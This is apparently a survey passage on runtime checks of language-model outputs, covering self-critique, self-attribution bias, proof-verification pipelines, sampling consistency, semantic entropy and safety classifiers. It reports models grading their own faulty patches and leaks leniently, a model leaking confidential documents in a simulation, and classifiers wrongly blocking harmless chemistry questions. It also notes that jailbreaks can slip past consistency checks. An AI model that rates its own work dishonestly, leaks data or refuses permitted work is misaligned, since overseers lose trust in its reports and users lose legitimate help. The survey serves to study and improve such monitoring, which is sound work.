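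Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the day became less accurate when they reviewed and revised their own answers. GPT-4 answered 200 school maths problems, reviewed its answers, and then answered again using its own feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier papers had reported gains, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change an answer that was already right.

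The models that Huang and colleagues tested are long out of date. They concluded that these models could not properly judge their own reasoning. That leaves open whether the models lacked the knowledge to spot an error or had it and didn't use it.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, built a test to separate the two. Each item is a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In one condition, the wrong answer appears in the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserts it into the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model continue. The text is the same in both, and only the marker of whose turn it is differs. The score is the share of items on which the model goes on to reach the correct answer. Tsui's measure compares the two scores:

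$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A gap of 0 means it makes no difference whether the error appears in the model's turn or the user's. A gap of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn, although it can correct the same error in the user's.

The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning before answering. The test items were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with real errors from language models. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

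| Average accuracy | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" cut the gap by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. An operator can't tell from these figures whether to add the word to every answer. Every item contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which is the damage that Huang and colleagues measured. The operator also needs to be able to insert text into the model's turn, which most closed models don't allow.

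Tsui attributes the gap to training data. Datasets for fine-tuning ordinary chat models consist mostly of polished answers, and the median example contains no words of self-correction. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 of these traces, its gap shrank by 76.0%. Models trained for reasoning had small gaps, some of them negative.

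Tsui also found some evidence in the models' activations. Subtracting a model's average activations in one condition from those in the other gives a direction that tracks whose turn the text is in. With the error still in the model's own turn, pushing the small Llama model's activations towards the user's-turn end of this direction raised its accuracy on the school maths set from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. A random push of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

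### Failing to look and failing to know

The 64.5% figure is about errors that Tsui chose and inserted, and the models could fix most of the same errors when they appeared in the user's message. Errors that a model makes itself are a harder test, since it may not know the right answer.

A less quoted part of Tsui's study tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on errors they had made naturally in maths and factual answers and had not corrected. Each model received its own errors as part of a user's message and caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. The samples were small, with 76 to 274 errors behind each percentage.

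In that 4% to 11%, the model had the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it. Many of the other errors probably reflect missing knowledge, but a model can also overlook something in a user's message, so Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound. They may also understate what a yes-or-no check could catch, because Tsui counts an error as caught only if the model then reaches the correct answer, whereas a checker just has to notice that something is wrong.

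A self-check can miss an error because the model doesn't attend to the relevant text or because it lacks the information to recognize the error. In the first case, a better prompt or a different placement of the text can help. In the second, rephrasing the question is unlikely to help, and the check needs outside information or a different checker. Self-critique is thus best suited to occasional errors such as sampling accidents, which the model can probably catch because it would usually have written something else. If the error comes from a false belief, the model will most likely confirm it when asked.

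### Lenient ratings

Tsui measured whether models correct errors, but a runtime check usually needs a rating or a verdict. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how ratings change when a model judges something it has just produced. They used 10 models and four coding and tool-use datasets:

- patches (code changes) for real software faults, with the projects' own tests as the measure of correctness
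- patches that contain a security hole because comments planted in the code had induced the model to write one
- 200 computer-use situations, many of them involving phishing or scam emails
- simulated company email accounts, from which the model could leak confidential documents

The models rated the same kind of action in three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in one response. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating.

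For the software faults, the results are given as AUROC, which is the chance that a checker scores a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the baseline it was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn and to 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn. A checker that used to rank about one pair in 100 the wrong way round now did so for 11 or 8 pairs in 100. The main reason was that ratings rose more for wrong patches than for right ones. (The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge here, while a figure caption names GPT-5.)

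The shift also changed decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after committing the leak. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. Ratings of the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patches to the model, to another model or to nobody. So deleting the words "you wrote this" from a prompt won't remove the bias if the patch is still in the model's own turn.

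More reasoning did not reliably help either, as Khullar and colleagues found no consistent effect when they varied the reasoning budget of Claude Sonnet 4. This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models hardly have a gap, but the tasks differed. Tsui's models were partway through a solution and could still change course, while those in Khullar's study were grading finished work. Training a model to backtrack while it solves a problem may do little to improve its grading afterwards.

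### A fresh context and a live test

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking the model to judge the action. The new context still shows how the action came about, but presents it as outside material. NeMo Guardrails already works this way, pasting the response into a separate prompt.

Anthropic has built the same separation into its service for running agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools). According to *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a list of criteria, and a grader with a separate context window compares the work against them. The grader reports which criteria the work meets, and the agent revises. The grader cannot see the agent's reasoning, according to *Outcomes*, a worked example in which the agent writes a research brief with citations. Khullar and colleagues would let the checker see the transcript,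 and their results do not show whether also hiding the reasoning is better.

The usual alternative to checking in a fresh context is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. This is simple to build and takes less compute, because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

Direct evidence that a fresh context improves a full written review is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 27.1% in the original session, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%.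 Even the fresh sessions found only 27% of the planted errors.

These results warrant some caution. Song left out one of the same-session runs because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant. The records of the other runs are also unverified. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeats the corrected comparison and adds reviewers from other developers.

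Another reason to expect a small difference in this experiment is that the model had not made the planted errors itself. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when a model judges what it has actually generated. When the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats.

This bias is easy to miss because developers often test a checker on a fixed collection of examples from other models or from people. A developer who did so here would have measured 0.99 and then deployed a checker that scores 0.89 or 0.92 in use. Any threshold set on those examples would also be too lenient, because the model rates its own bad patches higher. A sound test runs the generator on realistic requests, passes its outputs to the checker in exactly the format the live system uses, and compares the verdicts with independent labels.

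### Where checking and revising works

The best results for self-critique come from mathematical proofs, where systems generate a proof, verify it, and revise it in light of the faults they find. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did this with prompts alone. Their pipeline has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution.
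2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. In the role of a verifier, it goes through the solution step by step and writes a list of faults.
4. Optionally, it reviews the list and deletes faults that are not real.
5. It corrects the solution, which goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five verifications, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The verifier must classify each fault as a critical error or a justification gap, and its prompt forbids it to repair anything. A critical error breaks the argument, so the verifier ignores every later step that depends on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument, so the verifier assumes the step is true and continues checking. The model therefore gets a report on the whole proof, not just on its first fault.

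The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. These models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively, when they wrote 32 solutions and picked the best one themselves. The evaluation group MathArena later ran the Gemini version on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

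Some of this gain comes from extra reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first attempt. Huang and Yang point out that each further step lets the model use up to that many again. Their comparison doesn't give both sides the same total compute, so it can't separate the value of checking from the value of more reasoning.

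Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into the leniency problem and trained against it. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest assessment during training. For an output in the right format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

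Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), $s'$ is the score the model gave its own proof, and $m$ measures whether the faults the model listed are real and justify $s'$. A proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the model's assessment is fully accurate and nothing if the model claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

The trained model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs, and human experts graded the results. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

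Several features of proofs make them easier to check than to write. The writer has to find a complete argument, while the checker can reject a proof because of one broken step. The whole argument is on the page, so the checker needs no reference solution. Repeating the check raises the chance of finding a real flaw. Shao and colleagues also found that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so a further pass can filter out false alarms. A bare factual claim has few of these advantages because a wrong date, for example, contains no sign of the error.

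The difficulty of the problems also matters. By the formula for revision, a model that fails most olympiad problems has many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to spoil, whereas most of GPT-4's answers on school maths were already right.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their September 2026 system combined NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model with two versions of it that they had trained further on proofs. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold-medal cutoff.

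Tests on 30 other problems suggest that revising proofs can improve results more than generating additional first attempts. Doubling one trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the score of its top-ranked proofs only from 135 to 139 out of 210. In a separate run, the same version scored 180 with up to eight rounds of checking and revision. That run used far more computing and a different set-up, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

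The two trained versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were fully favourable. In a test on 300 mostly difficult proofs, with a jury of three other developers' models deciding which were correct, the system accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 fully favourable verdicts raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17.0%. The original model, without the extra training, accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs even when all eight of its verdicts had to be fully favourable.

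Rejecting four out of five correct proofs is tolerable here because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it later if it finds nothing better, whereas a false acceptance ends the search. Even with the strict check, the model verifiers at the competition credited two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

### The cost in calls

The procedures in this section differ enormously in price. The table counts calls to the model for one request or problem.

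| Procedure | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no check | 2 |
| One round of critique and revision | 3 |
| Two rounds of critique and revision | 5 |
| Huang and Yang, solution accepted without corrections | at least 7 |
| Shao and colleagues, first round only | 4,160 |
| Moshkov and colleagues, first round only | 6,528 |

The DeepSeekMath-V2 system starts with 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times, and can then run up to 16 rounds of revision. Moshkov and colleagues start with 384 proofs and check each one 16 times. Their competition run generated 2.31 billion tokens for six problems and took about 4,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). The six proofs they submitted were ready after less than a third of that.

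Calls also differ in length. A one-word verdict takes little compute beyond reading the draft, while a step-by-step review by a reasoning model can take as much as writing the draft, or more. Training may reduce the compute needed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained to solve maths problems with models trained to verify their own solutions. In the most striking of three comparisons, the model trained to solve problems averaged 38.9% accuracy over six benchmarks and used 4,458 tokens of reasoning on average, while the model trained to verify averaged 38.4% and used 1,152 tokens.

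## Comparing several samples of the same answer

A consistency check compares several answers to the same request instead of asking the model to judge its own work. If the model learned a fact well in training, most of the answers should contain it, while an invented detail will often change from one answer to the next.

The method needs no training, no reference text and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models.

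### Voting on the final answer

The simplest version suits questions with one short answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called it *self-consistency*. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Draw several complete responses at a temperature above 0.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and choose the most common answer.

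In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, answered 40 when the software always took the most probable token. Two sampled responses both reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more than mistaken ones do.

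Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win a vote with only 30% of the samples, provided that the wrong answers differ from one another. If the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, in 40 samples the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one gets about three. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

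A runtime check can also use the share of samples that agree on the most common answer. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with this share, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. For example, an operator could release the most common answer if at least 80% of the samples agree on it, and withhold it otherwise.

### Comparing sentence by sentence

A biography has no final answer to count. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore compared each sentence of a response with other responses to the same request. The best-performing version works like this:

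1. The model writes the main response.
2. It writes $N$ more responses to the same request.
3. For each sentence $i$ of the main response and each extra response $n$, a language model answers yes or no to whether the extra response supports the sentence.
4. The software records $x_i^n = 0$ for a yes, 1 for a no and 0.5 for anything else, and averages the results:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

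A sentence that every extra response supports scores 0, and one that none of them supports scores 1.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are false with the share of false sentences that the method flags. Random flagging would score 73, matching the percentage of sentences with errors, and the method scored 93 with 20 extra responses. On a harder test, finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the method scored 53, against 30 for random flagging.

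Replacing the extra responses with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation between the passage scores and the human ratings from 0.78 to 0.86. Comparing responses with one another therefore gave much, but not all, of the benefit of a reference text on this material.

### Grouping answers by meaning

"It's Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital" are different strings with the same meaning, so a simple count would treat them as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy* counts meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, brought the method to wide attention. (A *hallucination* is a fluent but false or unsupported statement.) Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the procedure step by step:

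1. Draw several answers and put the first one in a group of its own.
2. Compare each further answer with a representative of every existing group. A separate model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, checks both directions.
3. If each of the two answers follows from the other, add the new answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$:

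$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of Canada fall into groups of six for Ottawa, three for Toronto and one for Montreal. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Ten answers with different meanings give the maximum of 2.30, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and ten answers with the same meaning give 0. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5 would withhold the answer in the example.

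The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. If six answers were Toronto and three were Ottawa, the entropy would still be 0.90. If all ten were Toronto, it would be 0, and the wrong answer would appear certain. Semantic entropy measures how stable an answer is, so it helps detect false answers only because they tend to be less stable than true ones.

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets only *confabulations*, which they describe as the subset of hallucinations that are wrong and arbitrary.

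A small sample can also make an answer look more stable than it is. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of draws, ten samples will all agree on it 35% of the time, and five samples 59% of the time.

### How often errors are stable

A model can fail on every sample of a request but in a different way each time, as with Whisper's invented transcripts. Comparing the samples exposes these failures. A consistency check misses an error only if the samples repeat the same wrong content.

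Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia, ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share with an entropy of 0 is probably higher, because answers that repeat an error in different words are also grouped together.

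Across three small models and three sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied a harder class of errors, wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They put 22,267 factual questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found that such errors were 10 to 35 times as common in models trained to follow instructions as in the same models before that training.

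They then redrew 1,000 of these confident errors ten times each at several temperatures:

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error persisted at temperature 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| Error persisted at temperature 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| Correct answer appeared at temperature 0.7 | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Correct answer appeared at temperature 1.0 | 12.4% | 10.8% |

The paper describes the 68.4% figure inconsistently. The main text gives it as the share of errors that repeated, while an appendix gives it as the share of redraws that repeated the error. If the appendix is right, fewer errors would have recurred in all ten redraws.

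A separate test measured how well self-consistency could distinguish 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, which is close to guessing. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but an operator can calculate it only with access to those probabilities.

Raising the temperature hardly helped. At 1.0, samples disagreed on many more of the wrong answers, but the AUROC rose only to 0.548 and 0.525. Samples presumably disagreed on more of the correct answers too, so disagreement remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

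These results come from a deliberately difficult selection. When a model gives an answer at least 95% probability per token, little probability remains for alternatives, so the samples will agree more than usual. Confident errors made up about 11% of all Mistral's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's. If the persistence figures count errors, stable confident errors were roughly 7% and 9% of all wrong answers. These shares are broadly consistent with the 12% that Li and colleagues found, although errors outside the selection can also be stable.

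*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) selected questions by agreement instead of confidence, keeping only those on which five samples mostly agreed in meaning. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71 for two Llama models. Without the selection, its AUROC was highest on simple arithmetic word problems, at 0.78 to 0.90 across three models. This fits the idea behind self-consistency, since a slip in a calculation can produce many different wrong numbers, whereas a fact the model has learned wrongly produces the same wrong answer each time.

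In a long answer, samples can also agree because the text has to fit a statement the model invented earlier. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested this with four small Qwen3 models and checked their claims against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the one that started the run. These follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as common, 10,900 against 2,858. Extra samples that continue from text containing the invention start with the same error. Sampling whole answers from the beginning avoids this problem but takes more computing.

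Training can make a model's errors vary more between samples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. The models' wording then varied more in all answers, but their meaning varied mainly when they were hallucinating. In the best case, the AUROC for detecting hallucinations rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for a Qwen model on trivia questions. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.80, so the added variety explains only part of the gain.

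All the figures above on stable errors come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests used short factual questions. These figures show that stable errors are common enough to matter, but they don't give a rate for the much larger models most people now use.

### Agreement as a confidence signal

The largest direct test of agreement, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), used closed models. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The questions came from GPQA, where each has four options, and from AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

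Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was correct. Across all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to only 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The table shows what would have happened on GPQA if an operator had released only answers with at least 80% agreement. The last two columns follow from Ding's figures.

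| Model | Wrong overall | At least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 42% | 59% | 28% | 39% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% | 17% |

The full GPT-4.1's repeated answers matched most often, but they were no more accurate than the mini version's on the same questions. The check would have let through 71% of its wrong answers, and the failure rate would have fallen only from 52% to 48%. With the mini version prompted to reason first, the same threshold would have cut the failure rate by a third.

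Much of the error was stable across participants as well as samples. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the model look less accurate than it is.

The order of the answer options contributed to the agreement. On 48 GPQA questions, Ding shuffled the four options and drew 50 new samples for each order. The mini version's most common answer had the same content across orders for only 35% of the questions, and the full version's for 56%. Both models chose option D unusually rarely, whatever it contained. Fifty samples from one prompt see the options in the same order, so they can agree because of an option's position.

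The participants had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison between the mini and full versions on 48 questions, this time recording the versions and taking 20 samples per question. Each version was right 48% of the time, but average agreement was again higher for the full version, at 89% against 82%.

An exploratory check on the same number of GPQA questions used three Claude models, with ten samples per question. Opus 4.7, the largest, was the most consistent: at least eight of its ten samples agreed on 88% of the questions. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. When agreement was high, Opus's answer was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet's 20%.

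The difference in accuracy is about two questions out of 48, so it doesn't show that Sonnet is the better model. Ding also couldn't control the temperature. The check still shows, again, that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reached a similar conclusion by varying the prompt instead of resampling the same one. They tested 16 models on eight sets of questions, making changes such as reordering the options. On Med-HALT, a medical set, overall accuracy barely changed, but the chosen answer depended on the prompt for more than half of the questions.

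In one case, a pregnant woman has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different treatments when the order of the options changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A consistency check would flag only Llama3-8B.

Ganesh and colleagues found that existing detectors mainly pick up consistency rather than correctness, so their scores depend on the test set. Models answered only 25% to 30% of the questions correctly on both Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. But their errors were mostly unstable on Med-HALT and mostly stable on TruthfulQA, so a detector that does well on Med-HALT could do badly on TruthfulQA.

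### Using disagreement

Disagreement between samples is a useful warning, even though agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true. When ten samples give five different dates for the same event, at least four of the dates are wrong, and the model's answers are unreliable. A consistency check is good at catching invented details that change with every sample, such as names, dates and references.

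The natural response to a warning is to *abstain*, or tell the user that the system has no reliable answer. Drawing new samples achieves little, because the disagreement comes from the request and will most likely recur. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a possible safety gate in medicine and notes that abstaining in this way raises the accuracy of the remaining answers. The tetracycline case shows why a clinic would still need to check the answers that pass.

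The benefit of abstaining depends on the share of errors that are stable. On questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered with high confidence, Huang, Li and colleagues withheld answers when too few samples agreed. This removed 22 of 324 confident errors (6.8%) and kept 97.4% of the correct answers. The same rule would remove a larger share of errors on a set of questions where more of the errors were unstable.

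Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the collected answers, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus formed. This reduced the average number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8, and the error rate stayed the same.

### The price of extra samples

Drawing $K$ answers takes about $K$ times the generation work of drawing one. The software can process a shared prompt once and reuse the result, which saves a lot when the prompt is long and the answer is short. Comparing the answers costs extra:

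- **Voting** needs only a program that extracts and counts the answers.
- **SelfCheckGPT** needs one yes-or-no question for each sentence and extra response. For an average passage of eight sentences, 20 extra responses mean 160 questions. Manakul and colleagues got nearly the same correlation with human ratings from four extra responses (0.76 against 0.78), which means only 32 questions. Using a smaller model trained to detect contradictions, with 20 responses, gave 0.74 for less computing.
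- **Semantic entropy** with ten answers needs 18 one-way comparisons if all the answers mean the same and 90 if they all differ.

The delay from drawing several samples can be much smaller than the amount of computation suggests, because the samples are independent and the system can draw them all at once if it has enough hardware. The user waits for the slowest sample and for the comparison. If one answer in ten is unusually slow, a set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one slow answer. Stopping early saves computation but gives up some of the speed, because the system has to see some answers before it decides whether to draw more. Drawing samples in small batches keeps some of both benefits.

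### Text that is hard to compare

Numerical answers are simple to compare. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and said that extending it to open text would require a good measure of whether two texts agree. That measure is usually another model, which makes its own mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, partly for this reason.

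Longer answers are harder to group by meaning. Two good summaries of a report may select different details, so neither follows from the other, and a strict comparison puts them in separate groups. Checking sentence by sentence helps, but a single sentence can still combine a true claim with a false one, as Manakul and colleagues acknowledge. When a user wants variety, as in a request for ten poems about autumn, differences between the answers are not evidence of errors.

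Agreement between samples has no clear connection with harm. If a jailbreak works on every draw, ten sets of dangerous instructions may agree closely and pass the check. If they describe ten different methods, the check may block them, but it would also block ten different soup recipes. When a model refuses a dangerous request nine times and complies once, the disagreement is a useful warning about the request, but acting on it would usually mean blocking an appropriate refusal. The system could first label each sample as harmful or harmless and then compare the labels, but it would then depend on the labeling method, which needs only one sample to check for harm.

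## Secondary models: output classifiers, probes and cascades

A second model usually labels a sample as harmful or harmless. An output classifier scores the text, and the system blocks the answer if the score is above a threshold. Somebody has to build and maintain this extra model, but it can check for anything its builder can describe in rules or examples.

### From written rules to a classifier

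The traditional way to build a classifier is to collect thousands of examples, label them according to a written policy, and train a model on the labeled examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from the examples, and it must be retrained when the policy changes.

Language models can now write most of the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this to block help with chemical weapons:

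1. The developers write two lists of rules, which together they call a constitution. The harmful list covers topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals. The harmless list covers neighbouring topics, such as school chemistry and household products.
2. A model with no training to refuse writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
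3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection.

Training on examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier needs examples of harmless chemistry to learn where the boundary lies. The list even includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, because this classifier isn't supposed to block them. The developers also got better results by starting from a model without safety training, because safety training teaches a broader definition of harm than this classifier should use.

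The output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can halt an answer midway.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier stricter. Because harmful outputs are rare in ordinary traffic, even a small rate of false rejection can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those. If it also blocks 1% of harmless outputs, in a million outputs it blocks 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, so 92% of its blocks are mistakes. At a false-rejection rate of 0.1%, about half of its blocks are still mistakes.

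Sharma and colleagues therefore set limits on false rejections first, then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit allowed rejections to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

A limit on the average rate of wrongful rejections can still allow a much higher rate for some users, such as chemists. The finished classifiers wrongly rejected 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Wrongful rejections were still occurring in June 2026, when the question "What is protein?" triggered Claude Fable 5's filters, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

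### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

A developer can prompt a general model to judge each output instead of training a classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, and with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least.

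OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to apply written policies in general, and the developer supplies a specific policy with each request. This approach helps most when the policy changes often or when there are too few examples to train a classifier. It is slower, though, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

Even this general training helps. OpenAI reports that the 20-billion-parameter version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% on two sets of moderation examples, while the same model without the extra training scored 78.7% and 75.9%. F1 reflects both missed and wrongly flagged items.

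These comparisons come from companies testing their own products. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) is an independent comparison of four open guard models (classifiers that anyone can download) and six prompted general models on the same items, half of them harmful. The last column of the table below uses the odds formula for a single check. The figures for the three general models in the table are averages of Hu's results on the six sets that the guard models were also tested on.

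| Checker | False rejection | False acceptance | Odds of a bad item fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 8.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.9 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompted | 27% | 8% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 20% | 9% | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 82% | 9% | 2.0 |

The guards rejected fewer harmless items, but three of the four let through far more harmful ones than the stronger prompted models did. ShieldGemma's written policy covers only four types of harm, which explains much of its high miss rate. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with some of the test sets, so their results may overstate how well they perform.

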